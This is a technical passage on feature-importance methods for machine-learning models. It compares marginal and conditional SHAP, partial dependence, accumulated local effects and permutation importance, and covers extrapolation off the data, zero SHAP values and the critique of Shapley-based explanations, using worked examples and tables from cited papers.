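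The global conditional SHAP score for x₁ is the average size of x₁ − 0.45x₂. The variance of x₁ − 0.45x₂ is 1 + 0.45² − 2 × 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.39, so its standard deviation is 0.63 and its average size is 0.63 × 0.80 = 0.50. The score for x₂ is the average size of 0.45x₂, which is 0.36. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) derives the mean squared conditional SHAP values for any correlation ρ. They are 1 − 3ρ²/4 for x₁ and ρ²/4 for x₂, so both approach ¼ as ρ approaches 1.

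Conditional SHAP can even rank an ignored input above one that the model uses. If the model is f = x₁ + 0.4x₃, with x₃ standard normal and independent of the other inputs, x₃ scores 0.32 and the ignored input x₂ scores 0.36.

### Describing the model or the data

Whether x₂ should get 0 or 0.36 depends on the question. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, interpret the model f = x₁ in two settings. In a court, x₁ records whether a convict has reoffended before, x₂ is race, and the model predicts reoffending. The convict is entitled to know that the model doesn't use race, so x₂ should get zero. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate, x₂ is obesity, and the model predicts a heart attack. Here they argue that x₂ should get some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and so the predicted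 risk.

A score of zero for race shows that the model doesn't use race directly, but earlier convictions could still carry racial differences into the predictions. In the hospital example, the argument for crediting obesity is causal, while conditional SHAP uses only association, so it would give the same credit to a harmless consequence of a high heart rate. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and use conditional SHAP because analysts often don't know the causal relations.

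They propose splitting each conditional SHAP value into a direct part, from the model's response to the input, and an indirect part, which comes through the inputs that depend on it. The whole 0.45x₂ is indirect, so the convict would see a direct effect of zero. The value of x₁ is entirely direct, but it is still x₁ − 0.45x₂, so the direct part differs from the marginal SHAP value.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) separates two questions: whether an input helps to predict the outcome by itself, and whether it still helps when all the other inputs are known. A noisy copy of x₁ helps by itself but adds nothing once x₁ is known. The paper points out that no single score can measure both. In the derivation above, the contribution of x₂ is 0.9x₂ by itself and 0 when x₁ is known, and conditional SHAP averages the two to give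 0.45x₂.

Researchers haven't settled on marginal or conditional worth as the default. Boetius and colleagues (2026) described the marginal worth as standard, but Olsen and Christensen (2026) wrote in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* that the conditional one had become standard. Gnasso (2026) wrote in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, default to marginal values.

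Gnasso also proposes a global score for the conditional version. It measures how much knowing an input improves a guess at the model's prediction, averaged over the orders in which inputs can be revealed. In the example, it gives x₁ 0.595 of the variance and x₂ 0.405. He also provides confidence intervals and a significance test. With enough rows, the test would find x₂ significant even in a model that ignores it, which is correct if the question is about information in the data.

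#### Estimating conditional SHAP

There are two main ways to estimate the expected predictions in conditional SHAP. One is to model the distribution of the inputs and sample from it. The other is to train a regression for each coalition that predicts the model's output from only the inputs in that coalition, so ten inputs require 1,022 regressions.

Olsen and Christensen replaced these with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets that makes predictions for a new table without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests and only slightly worse than the best in the others, at a fraction of the running time. On eight correlated normal inputs, methods that assume a normal distribution still did best, but they became notably less accurate when the data followed a different distribution.

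### Queries where a network has no data

Extrapolation caused no trouble for f = x₁, because the formula is known everywhere. A trained network is only constrained near its training rows. For example, a network could compute

f = x₁ + 5 × max(0, |x₁ − x₂| − 1.5).

The network needs only two hidden units to compute the second term. Because x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1.5 in about one row in 1,250, the mean squared change the term makes to the predictions is about 0.0005 when x₁ has a variance of 1. Its effect would be hard to detect on an ordinary test set.

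Partial dependence breaks the correlation when it computes the curve of x₂, and in 29% of the resulting pairs the two inputs differ by more than 1.5. The curve rises from 0.3 at x₂ = 0 to 3.5 at x₂ = 2 or −2, and the partial dependence score of x₂ is 1.14 instead of 0. The root mean square marginal SHAP score of x₂ is smaller, at 0.35, because SHAP averages two comparisons. When x₂ enters first, the prediction moves from intact rows to mismatched ones, and when it enters second, it moves from mismatched rows to the intact row being explained. The resulting errors have opposite signs and largely cancel.

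In a partial dependence curve for x₁ or x₂, every query takes one of them from the grid and the other from a data row, so the two values can be mismatched. In a curve for a third input, both come from the same row, so none are mismatched.

Marginal SHAP mismatches x₁ and x₂ whenever exactly one of them is known. The SHAP value of x₁ compares the worth just before x₁ enters with the worth just after. The pair is mismatched before x₁ enters if x₂ is already known, and after x₁ enters if it is not, so half of the queries for x₁ use a mismatched pair. For a third input, the pair is mismatched on both sides of the comparison if that input enters between x₁ and x₂, which happens in a third of the orders.

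| Score being computed | Partial dependence | Marginal SHAP | SHAP with every unknown input drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | all | half | three quarters |
| Any other input | none | one third | two thirds |

These shares hold for any number of inputs. Partial dependence therefore makes off-data queries mainly when scoring the correlated inputs, while SHAP makes them when scoring every input. When SHAP scores a third input, however, the two predictions it compares contain the same mismatched pair, so the errors cancel unless the network's off-data behavior also depends on that input.

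The last column refers to a variant that draws each unknown input from a different background row. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of SHAP variants, found that analysts rated this variant the clearest, although it produces the largest number of impossible input combinations.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tested classifiers that matched a known rule on the data but differed from it elsewhere. The larger the difference, the further their marginal SHAP values could be from the rule's. Averaging only over input combinations near the data kept most errors between −0.2 and 0.2. Conditional SHAP values were also less sensitive to the difference, but they could be biased when the inputs were highly correlated.

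The problem is worst for models that detect unusual rows. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explained an outlier detector that had 20 inputs. Splicing normal rows together created combinations that the detector treated as outliers, so the explanation partly described outliers created by the method.

### Trained networks with correlated inputs

The constructed network shows what could go wrong, and experiments show how often it does. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, traced misleading rankings to extrapolation using the formula

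Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise,

with ten inputs uniform between 0 and 1. They trained linear models, random forests and networks with 20 hidden units on 2,000 rows, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. With independent inputs, all three kinds of model gave the order of the coefficients. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked these two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear models kept the right order.

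Hooker and Mentch then lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the number of rows. As the data grew, the excess importance disappeared when the correlation was weak but only shrank when it was strong, and the pair still ranked too high even with 5,000 rows.

They also trained 100 networks on 200 rows of a two-input problem in which the outcome was x₁ plus noise. The networks' predictions were similar near the diagonal, where the data lay, and differed more the farther they were from it. Their individual conditional expectation curves followed the formula where there were data but could diverge widely elsewhere, which also made the partial dependence curves more variable. Forests instead averaged distant rows to make predictions in the empty corners, which consistently made x₂ look important.

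Hooker and Mentch did not compute SHAP values. Networks also don't always over-rank correlated inputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input experiment with 2,000 rows. Their networks had a mean squared error of about 0.01 on new data, equal to the variance of the noise. The permutation importance of x₁ and x₂ in these networks stayed close to its value for independent inputs, and only the forests inflated it. Perhaps the networks had learned the straight-line formula so closely that their predictions followed it even where there was no data.

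#### A SHAP value of 448 for an $8,800 house

Borgonovo and colleagues also calculated SHAP values for models of Boston house prices, which are measured in thousands of dollars and average about 22.5. The best model on test data was a linear regression with interactions between pairs of inputs, with an R² of 0.92. For a house worth 8.8, which the model priced at 6.0, the property-tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. By local accuracy, the other inputs together contributed about −465. The predictions used to calculate the 448 included a price of about −1,000. The high test R² did not reflect such errors because the test rows had the same correlations as the training rows.

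For the same regression, permutation importance ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with a score of about 220. Borgonovo and colleagues then restricted the shuffling. They converted each input to a normal scale, predicted it from the other inputs, shuffled only the prediction errors and converted the results back. The score fell to 0.72. A second restricted method, which generates synthetic inputs with the same correlations, gave a score of 54. Both methods remove some extrapolation, but not the same amount.

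The effect was much smaller for a network with two hidden layers of seven units. All three methods ranked highway access and the tax rate first, followed by the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. The score for highway access was still about 300% higher with unrestricted shuffling than with the first restricted method.

### Accumulated local effects

The *accumulated local effects* (ALE) curve of an input avoids most off-data queries by changing the input only a little at a time. Apley and Zhu proposed it in 2020 as an alternative to the partial dependence curve. For an input x₁, the calculation is:

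1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals with equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row, run the model with x₁ at the lower end of the row's interval and again at the upper end, leaving the other inputs alone. The difference is the row's *local effect*.
3. Average the local effects within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and subtract the mean of the resulting curve.

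A row with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.9 might produce queries at x₁ = 1.9 and x₁ = 2.1, but never at x₁ = −2. The calculation takes two model runs per row, regardless of the number of intervals.

Using differences keeps the effect of one input out of another's curve. In the model f = x₁, the average prediction among rows with a given x₂ is 0.9x₂, so a curve of those averages would wrongly show an effect of x₂. Moving x₂ within an interval doesn't change any row's prediction, so the ALE curve of x₂ is flat. The ALE curve of x₁ is x₁. In an additive model, ALE and partial dependence both recover each input's function up to a constant, even when the inputs are strongly correlated.

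When inputs interact, the partial dependence and ALE curves can differ. Suppose f = x₁x₂ with the two normal inputs of this section. The partial dependence curve of x₁ is flat because x₂ averages zero. The local effect of x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.9x₁ among rows with that value of x₁, so the ALE curve is 0.45x₁² minus a constant. Its standard deviation is 0.64, but would be zero if the inputs were independent. An ALE score describes how the model behaves along the data, so it can change with the correlation even when the model doesn't.

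#### Linking local effects into paths

The standard deviation of an ALE curve is a natural score, but step 3 averages away interactions. Zhu and Apley's path-based score skips that step. It links all the local effects into paths, each with one local effect from every interval. Each path gives its own curve of x₁. The score is the variance of these curves over all paths and all values of x₁, and Zhu and Apley report its square root. If the model is additive in x₁, all the paths give the same curve and the score equals the ordinary ALE score. Otherwise it is larger, and the difference measures interaction.

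The result depends on which local effects are linked. One version sorts the effects by size within each interval and links those of equal rank across intervals. If a model's output is jagged, this inflates the score by collecting all the downward jitters on one path and all the upward ones on another. The other version links similar rows. It splits the rows in every interval on another input, at that input's median within the interval, choosing the input whose two halves have the most different local effects. It repeats this until each path has one row per interval.

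Zhu and Apley found this difference in a random forest trained on data from a formula that doesn't include x₄. The score for x₄ was 0.213 with sorted paths and 0.041 with connected paths. For a neural network, which is usually smoother than a random forest, the scores were 0.022 and 0.021.

In the previous section's switching model, where x₁ selects between x₀ and x₂, the ordinary ALE score of x₁ is zero, but its path-based score is 0.58, above the 0.41 of x₀ and x₂. Permutation importance ranks all three equally. The path-based score of x₁ is higher partly because the method sets every curve to zero at one common point. For x₁, that point has to lie on one side of the jump, so the curve has the jump's full height on the other side.

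#### What the path-based score fixes

Zhu and Apley tested the scores on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.97. The outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. They drew 200 rows, trained a network, scored its inputs and repeated this 100 times. The formula implies scores of 0.29 for x₁ and 0.30 for x₂.

| Score | x₁, mean (standard deviation) | x₂, mean (standard deviation) | Average gap | Scores in the network with the largest gap |
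|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based, connected | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.050 | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| Marginal SHAP, root mean square | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.127 | 0.689 and 0.005 |
| Permutation importance, root | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.139 | 0.201 and 0.930 |

Permutation importance has a larger scale, so only the ratio between its two scores matters. All three methods were about right when averaged over the networks. But marginal SHAP could be badly off for any one network, and an analyst normally has only one. Every network's cross-validated R² was close to the best possible, so an analyst could not use it to identify the networks where marginal SHAP was badly off.

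However, the comparison treats the formula as the truth, while the scores are supposed to describe the network. The network with scores of 0.689 and 0.005 may respond almost only to x₁ when the two inputs don't follow their usual correlation. In that case marginal SHAP described the function correctly, and the mistake is treating the function's behavior away from the data as something the network learned. ALE describes only the part of the function that the network could learn from the data.

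More data helped in a second test, which had 10,000 rows and four inputs. In this test, x₁ and x₂ interacted, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₃. In the formula, x₁ and x₂ are equally important and x₃ is less so. Marginal SHAP ranked them correctly for a neural network, with scores of 1.31 for x₁, 1.34 for x₂ and 1.13 for x₃. For a random forest with a similar R², the scores were 1.28, 1.05 and 1.37, wrongly ranking x₃ first. The connected path scores were 1.63, 1.63 and 1.14 for the network and 1.69, 1.65 and 1.24 for the forest. Zhu and Apley checked the models on rows with independent inputs and found that the network extrapolated better than the forest.

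They did not test partial dependence scores. The count of mismatched queries suggests that these scores would be at least as exposed as SHAP for the correlated inputs and less exposed for the rest.

#### What it costs

On a laptop, with 10,000 to 17,000 rows, the path-based score took up to about three seconds per input to compute. Permutation importance with 50 shuffles took 10 seconds to a minute, and marginal SHAP took 12 to 40 minutes.

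The main drawback of a path-based score is that it ranks inputs over a whole data set but doesn't explain individual predictions. The scores also don't add up to a meaningful total. Zhu and Apley chose this deliberately, because if the scores had to add up to the variance of the predictions, the score of x₁ in a linear model would depend on the coefficient of x₂ and on the correlation between the two inputs. Categorical inputs need an extra step that orders their values so that neighboring values belong to similar rows.

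Wide intervals move rows further from where they started, which brings back some extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two other scores based on the ALE design. One averages the squared local effects without accumulating them, so it shrinks as the intervals get narrower. On the ten-input formula, both its values and its ranking were far from the reference. The other averages squared slopes. It gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as if there were no correlation. That result matches the coefficients but not the reference Borgonovo and colleagues had chosen, which respects the correlation.

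### Inputs that share information

That reference is the conditional version of permutation importance, which replaces x₁ only with values that are plausible given the other inputs. When x₂ nearly determines x₁, these values are all close to the original, and the predictions barely move. The score of x₁ and x₂ therefore falls from 0.167 with independent inputs to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9, below the 0.044 of x₇, which has half their coefficient.

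Hooker and Mentch call this the *compensation effect*. They proved that in linear models, conditional shuffling and retraining without the input give the same score, up to a constant factor. With normally distributed inputs and a correlation of 0.9, both methods give x₁ 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the score it would have if it were independent. They accepted this reduction to stay near the data. Zhu and Apley consider the understatement just as serious as extrapolation.

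Conditional SHAP behaves less predictably. The table gives root mean square scores for the model f = x₁ + bx₂ + 0.5x₃, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and x₃ is independent of both.

| Coefficient b | Input | Marginal SHAP, ALE | Conditional SHAP | Conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | 1 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0 | x₂ | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | x₁ and x₂, each | 1 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
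| −1 | x₁ and x₂, each | 1 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Any | x₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Conditional permutation always ranks x₁ below x₃, although x₁'s coefficient is twice as large. Conditional SHAP ranks x₁ below x₃ only when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. When the signs match, it slightly overstates x₁'s importance, because learning x₁ also raises the expected value of x₂.

The low score for b = −1 has some justification. Because x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together in the data, x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.45, and 0.5x₃ moves the predictions slightly more than the pair does. Zhu and Apley object that somebody may later control the two inputs separately. If x₁ and x₂ became independent, the standard deviation of x₁ − x₂ would be 1.41, and the pair would matter far more than x₃.

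Hooker and Mentch's most reliable check is to remove or shuffle both correlated inputs together and retrain the model, because no single-input score measures their joint importance. For b = −1, the standard deviation of the joint effect is 0.45, close to x₃'s 0.5, while marginal SHAP gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 1 each. Marginal SHAP measures how strongly the model responds to each input, but the correlation determines whether that response appears in its predictions.

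## A function that depends on an input with zero SHAP values

Correlation between inputs can raise a marginal SHAP score or lower it, even to exactly zero for an input that the model uses. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed an example in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. The data lie on a ring in the plane of two inputs. The model's output on the ring clearly changes with input 1, but the marginal SHAP value of input 1 is zero at every data point. Its global SHAP score is therefore also zero, so anyone who deletes the inputs with the lowest SHAP scores would delete input 1.

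Scientists often select inputs by these scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent papers that average absolute SHAP values, including one on wastewater treatment that picked the top 4 of 32 inputs for closer study. They add that scientists are usually careful about deleting inputs outright.

They found the ring model with a linear program, a method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. They divided the plane into grid cells and gave the function one value in each. SHAP values are weighted sums of the function's values, so requiring a SHAP value of zero in every cell of the ring gives linear constraints. Among the functions that met these constraints, they solved for the one that differed most between two chosen cells with the same x₂ and different x₁. The same method also produced smaller examples, on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids.

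### Four data points on a circle

An example that is easy to check by hand has four equally common rows, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the model

f = x₁ − 4x₁x₂².

In every row one of the inputs is 0, so the second term vanishes and the model returns x₁. To explain the prediction of 1 at (1, 0), start with the worths:

- With nothing known, the average prediction is 0.
- With only x₁ = 1 known, x₂ takes the values 0, 0, 1 and −1 from the four rows. The predictions are 1, 1, −3 and −3, which average −1.
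- With only x₂ = 0 known, the predictions are 1, −1, 0 and 0, which average 0.
- With both known, the prediction is 1.

If x₁ enters first it adds −1, and if it enters second it adds 1, so its SHAP value is 0 and x₂ gets the whole difference of 1. The same happens at (−1, 0) with the signs reversed. At the other two points, both SHAP values are 0. The global SHAP scores are therefore 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, although x₁ alone determines all four predictions.

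The cause is the function's value of −3 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are not in the data. This value pulls the average for x₁ = 1 as far below zero as the real prediction is above it. The data don't determine the function's values at these points, so replacing the 4 with a different coefficient c leaves the four predictions on the data unchanged but can change the scores considerably.

| c | Prediction at (1, 1) | Global SHAP score of x₁ | Global SHAP score of x₂ | Partial dependence score of x₁ |
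|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 6 | −5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.41 |

The partial dependence score of x₂ is 0 for every c. The SHAP score of x₁ is exactly zero only when c = 4, and nothing in particular drives training to that value. A score that is too low is much easier to get, since any c between 0 and 8 gives x₁ less than the 0.5 it gets when the model is x₁. Conditional SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0 for every c, because it evaluates the model only on the four rows.

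The same trick works on a whole circle. For data spread evenly around the unit circle, take

f = x₁ − 2x₁(1 − x₁² − x₂²)² / (x₁⁴ − x₁² + 3/8).

The squared bracket is zero on the circle, so the model returns x₁ there. For a fixed x₁, the denominator is the average of the squared bracket over the x₂ values in the data. The subtracted term therefore averages 2x₁, which makes the partial dependence curve −x₁ and the SHAP value of x₁ zero everywhere on the circle. Someone could also deliberately choose a model's outputs away from the data in this way to hide its use of an input.

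### What zero SHAP values imply

With two inputs, it is possible to work out exactly what a model with zero SHAP values must look like on the data. Let m be the average prediction and P₁ and P₂ the partial dependence curves. Since x₁ enters first in half of the orders and second in the other half,

φ₁ = ½ [ P₁(x₁) − m ] + ½ [ f(x₁, x₂) − P₂(x₂) ].

If φ₁ is zero at every data point, then at every data point

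f(x₁, x₂) = m + P₂(x₂) − P₁(x₁).

Suppose the model still depends on x₁ there, meaning that two data points with the same x₂ have different predictions. The terms m and P₂ are the same for both points, so P₁ must differ. The partial dependence curve of x₁ is therefore not flat, and x₁'s score is above zero. In the four-point example, partial dependence ranks the inputs correctly, with a score of 0.71 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

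However, the curve's direction is wrong. P₁ enters the formula with a minus sign, so where x₂ stays the same, the predictions in the data fall as the curve rises. In the example, the curve falls from 1 to −1 as x₁ rises from −1 to 1, while the actual predictions rise from −1 to 1.

With two inputs, a zero SHAP score and a flat partial dependence curve together show that the predictions on the data don't need x₁. This is no longer true with three inputs. Add an independent input x₃ that is −1 or 1 with equal probability to the four points, and let

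f = x₁x₃(1 − 6x₂²).

On the data, the model returns x₁x₃. All three partial dependence curves are flat, so partial dependence scores every input zero. The SHAP value of x₁ depends only on coalitions that include x₃, because every other coalition has a worth of zero. Adding x₁ when only x₃ is known changes the worth from 0 to −2x₁x₃, with a weight of 1/6. Adding it when x₂ and x₃ are known changes the worth from 0 to x₁x₃, with a weight of 1/3. These contributions cancel, and the same happens for x₃, so SHAP assigns every prediction entirely to x₂, the only input the model doesn't need on the data.

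### Shuffling the columns first

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a repair that takes one extra step:

1. Shuffle each column of the data independently. Each input keeps its own values but loses its connection to the others.
2. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled rows as background data too.
3. Average the absolute values as usual.

In the four-point example, shuffling produces all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1, and both inputs are nonzero in a quarter of the shuffled rows. The SHAP value of x₁ becomes −2x₁x₂², which is 2 or −2 in those rows and 0 elsewhere. The global score of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as x₂'s. In the three-input example, all three inputs score 0.5 after shuffling.

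#### Exact zeros

The theorem for exact zeros covers every combination of values that can be made by choosing each input's value separately from its own column. An input's SHAP value is zero at all of these combinations if and only if the model ignores the input at all of them. This holds whether the background data are the original rows or shuffled ones.

With two inputs, if φ₁ is zero at every combination, then f = m + P₂ − P₁ at every combination. Averaging both sides over the values of x₂ in the data, with x₁ fixed, gives P₁(x₁) on the left by definition and a constant minus P₁(x₁) on the right. So P₁ is constant, and f depends only on x₂. This argument fails on the ring because the average over x₂ includes combinations where the formula need not hold.

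With more inputs, the SHAP value can be written as A − B, where A averages the worths of the coalitions that contain the input and B averages the worths of those that don't. B can't depend on the input. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, A equals B, so A can't depend on the input either. It remains to show that A is independent of the input only if f is.

Each worth is computed by averaging f, an operation that acts on f like a matrix. When inputs are correlated, the order of two such operations can change the result, which makes a sum of them hard to analyse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie algebra theory to show that one choice of coordinates makes all these matrices triangular, with only zeros and ones on the diagonal. With d inputs, the full coalition contributes f itself with weight 1/d, so every diagonal entry of A is at least 1/d. A triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal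 is invertible, so the step from f to A loses no information.

#### Small scores

A global SHAP score is rarely exactly zero, so analysts need a bound for small scores. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and an input's global score on the shuffled data is ε, then some function that ignores the input has a mean squared difference from the model of at most d²ε over the shuffled rows.

The factor d² comes from the functional decomposition. Shuffling makes the inputs independent, so the components are uncorrelated. SHAP divides each component equally among the inputs in it, so an input's mean squared SHAP value is the sum of the variances of the components that include it, each divided by the square of the number of inputs in that component. Averaging the input out of the model removes those components entirely, so the mean squared change in the output is the sum of their full variances.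 No component involves more than d inputs, so this change is at most d² times the mean squared SHAP value. With outputs between 0 and 1, SHAP values lie between −1 and 1, so their squares are never larger than their absolute values. So if the mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε, the mean squared value is too.

In the switching model, the selector x₁ has a mean squared SHAP value of 1/24, and averaging it out gives a mean squared error of 1/6. The error is 4 times larger because each of x₁'s interactions involves two inputs. More generally, k² can replace d² if no interaction involves more than k inputs.

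Without such a limit the bound is weak. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, replacing it with its average prediction gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.0025 with ten inputs, or below 0.000025 with a hundred.

The bound also applies to the shuffled rows, which may look little like the data. Suppose x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and nine other 0/1 inputs always equal each other in the data but are independent of x₁. The model returns x₁ if the nine are equal and 0 otherwise. On the data the model is simply x₁, and leaving x₁ out gives a mean squared error of 0.25. After shuffling, the nine inputs agree in only one row out of 256. The global SHAP score of x₁ then falls from 0.3 on the original data to about 0.002, so the repair makes an essential input look negligible.

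A score of exactly zero does not have this problem, because the theorem then covers every combination of input values, including those in the data. For small scores, it is safer to also check the effect of removing the input on the real rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to make a common practice sounder, but they don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating inputs and say that better methods exist.

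#### Kernel SHAP and partial dependence

A similar guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP estimates, even if they are far from the true SHAP values. If the average absolute estimate on the shuffled data is ε, the bound becomes d²(ε + η), where η is the gap between this average and its limit as the sample grows. With unlimited data, Kernel SHAP computes a weighted sum of coalition worths. Of these weights, the proof requires only that they are never negative for coalitions that contain the input and equal 1/d for the full coalition. The theorem doesn't include a rate at which η shrinks, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that found η to be small in practice.

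Partial dependence has no such guarantee, even after shuffling. In the model x₃ + 4x₁x₂, the inputs are already independent, so shuffling changes nothing, and the partial dependence curves of x₁ and x₂ stay flat no matter how large their interaction is.

### A high score for an input that does not matter

SHAP can also make the opposite error and give a large value to an input that doesn't matter. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that this happens even when the inputs are independent and the SHAP values are exact. Their argument depends on a definition of which inputs matter to a single prediction.

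A set of inputs is *sufficient* if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. An input is *relevant* to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. The relevant inputs are also the ones that appear in some minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction. This gives the definition some intuitive appeal, because the smallest change that flips a prediction never needs to include an irrelevant input.

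One of their examples is a version of the switching model with 0/1 inputs. The output is x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0, and all eight input combinations are equally likely.

| Row (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Prediction | Minimal sufficient sets | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ | SHAP value of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | {x₁, x₂} | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

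In the row (1, 0, 1), x₃ is irrelevant but has a SHAP value of 1/8. In the row (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but has a SHAP value of 0.

In a second paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva constructed a function whose irrelevant input has the largest SHAP value. The output is 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0. In the row (1, 1, 1, 1), the prediction is 0, and x₄ is irrelevant because the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁, x₂, x₃}. Yet its SHAP value is 0.17, while the other three inputs have −0.12 each. The paper also proves that such functions exist for any number of inputs from four up.

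Models with numerical outputs have the same problem. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example with two 0/1 inputs, x₁ and x₂. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, the output is 1 + 2α if x₂ is 1 and 1 − 6α if x₂ is 0. When both inputs are 1, x₁ alone guarantees the prediction, but its SHAP value is 0. The SHAP value of x₂ is α, which can be any number.

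#### How often it happens

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees to see whether such cases occur outside constructed examples. Some irrelevant input had a larger absolute SHAP value than some relevant one in 151 of 768 rows (19.7%) for a tree that diagnoses meningitis, and in 82 of 486 rows (about 17%) for a textbook tree that judges whether a fruit is ripe. For decision diagrams built from five public data sets, the rates ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

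In one row of the meningitis tree, the patient is over five, lives in a rural area, and has no vomiting or petechiae (small red spots on the skin). Age and area together guarantee the prediction, and so do age and the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is −0.14, while area and vomiting each have a value of 0.045.

These rates treat every combination of input values as equally likely. The 768 rows of the meningitis tree are all the possible combinations of its nine inputs, not patients, so the share of real cases with the problem could be higher or lower.

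#### Replies to the critique

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that continued use of Shapley values in high-risk domains will inevitably lead people to overlook important inputs. NeurIPS, the conference that had published Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper, rejected the second of the papers in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose the rejection and recommend reading the public reviews.

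The main objection Huang and Marques-Silva answer is that SHAP and relevance may measure different things. They reply that they can't see what meaning SHAP values could have that would not mislead people in such cases. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that an input with no influence on a prediction gets a contribution of zero.

The objection is a good one, because "no influence" in the null-player axiom means adding nothing to any coalition, and x₄ adds something in the four-input function. With no inputs known, the chance of an output of 1 is 3/16, and learning that x₄ is 1 raises it to 3/8. So x₄ should get a positive share of the difference between this prediction and the average. The examples don't contradict the axioms, but they refute the common reading that a large SHAP value marks an input that could have changed the prediction.

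The critique also matters less for rankings over a whole data set, because relevance is defined for single rows. In the four-input function, x₄ is relevant in eleven of the sixteen rows. Its global SHAP score is 0.19, against 0.09 for each of the other inputs, and its partial dependence score is 0.19, against 0.06. Both methods rank x₄ first, which is sensible because the output is always 0 when x₄ is 0.

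If a model depends on an input, two possible rows differ only in that input and have different predictions, so the input is relevant in both. The model therefore ignores any input that is irrelevant in every row, and that input's SHAP values are all zero. By the theorem for exact zeros, if every combination of values can occur, an input whose SHAP values are all zero is also irrelevant in every row. An averaged score can still rank inputs in a debatable order, but in that setting it is zero exactly for the inputs that are irrelevant in every row.

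#### A different definition of worth

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a better definition of SHAP values could be both correct and quick to compute. They suggested instead listing all the minimal sufficient sets and ranking inputs by how often they appear in those sets, giving smaller sets more weight. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues had concluded that the problem was the worth assigned to each coalition, not Shapley's formula. They instead give a coalition a worth of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, like winning and losing coalitions in a vote. Irrelevant inputs then always get zero. In the row (1, 1, 1) of the 0/1 switching model, a coalition wins if it contains x₂ and at least one of x₁ and x₃. This is Shapley's glove game with x₂ as the right glove, so x₂ gets 2/3 and the other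 two get 1/6 each.

These shares add up to 1 in every row, however far the prediction is from the average. Averaging them over a data set would measure how much each input helps guarantee predictions, not how far it moves them. For a numerical output, the analyst also has to decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same.

The new definition doesn't avoid off-data evaluation either, because a guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of the other inputs. In the four-point example, x₁ determines every prediction in the data. But at (1, 0), knowing that x₁ is 1 doesn't guarantee the prediction of 1, because the model would return −3 at (1, 1), which is not in the data. The only sufficient set is {x₁, x₂}, so each input gets ½.

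## Rebuilding a network's predictions from each method's curves

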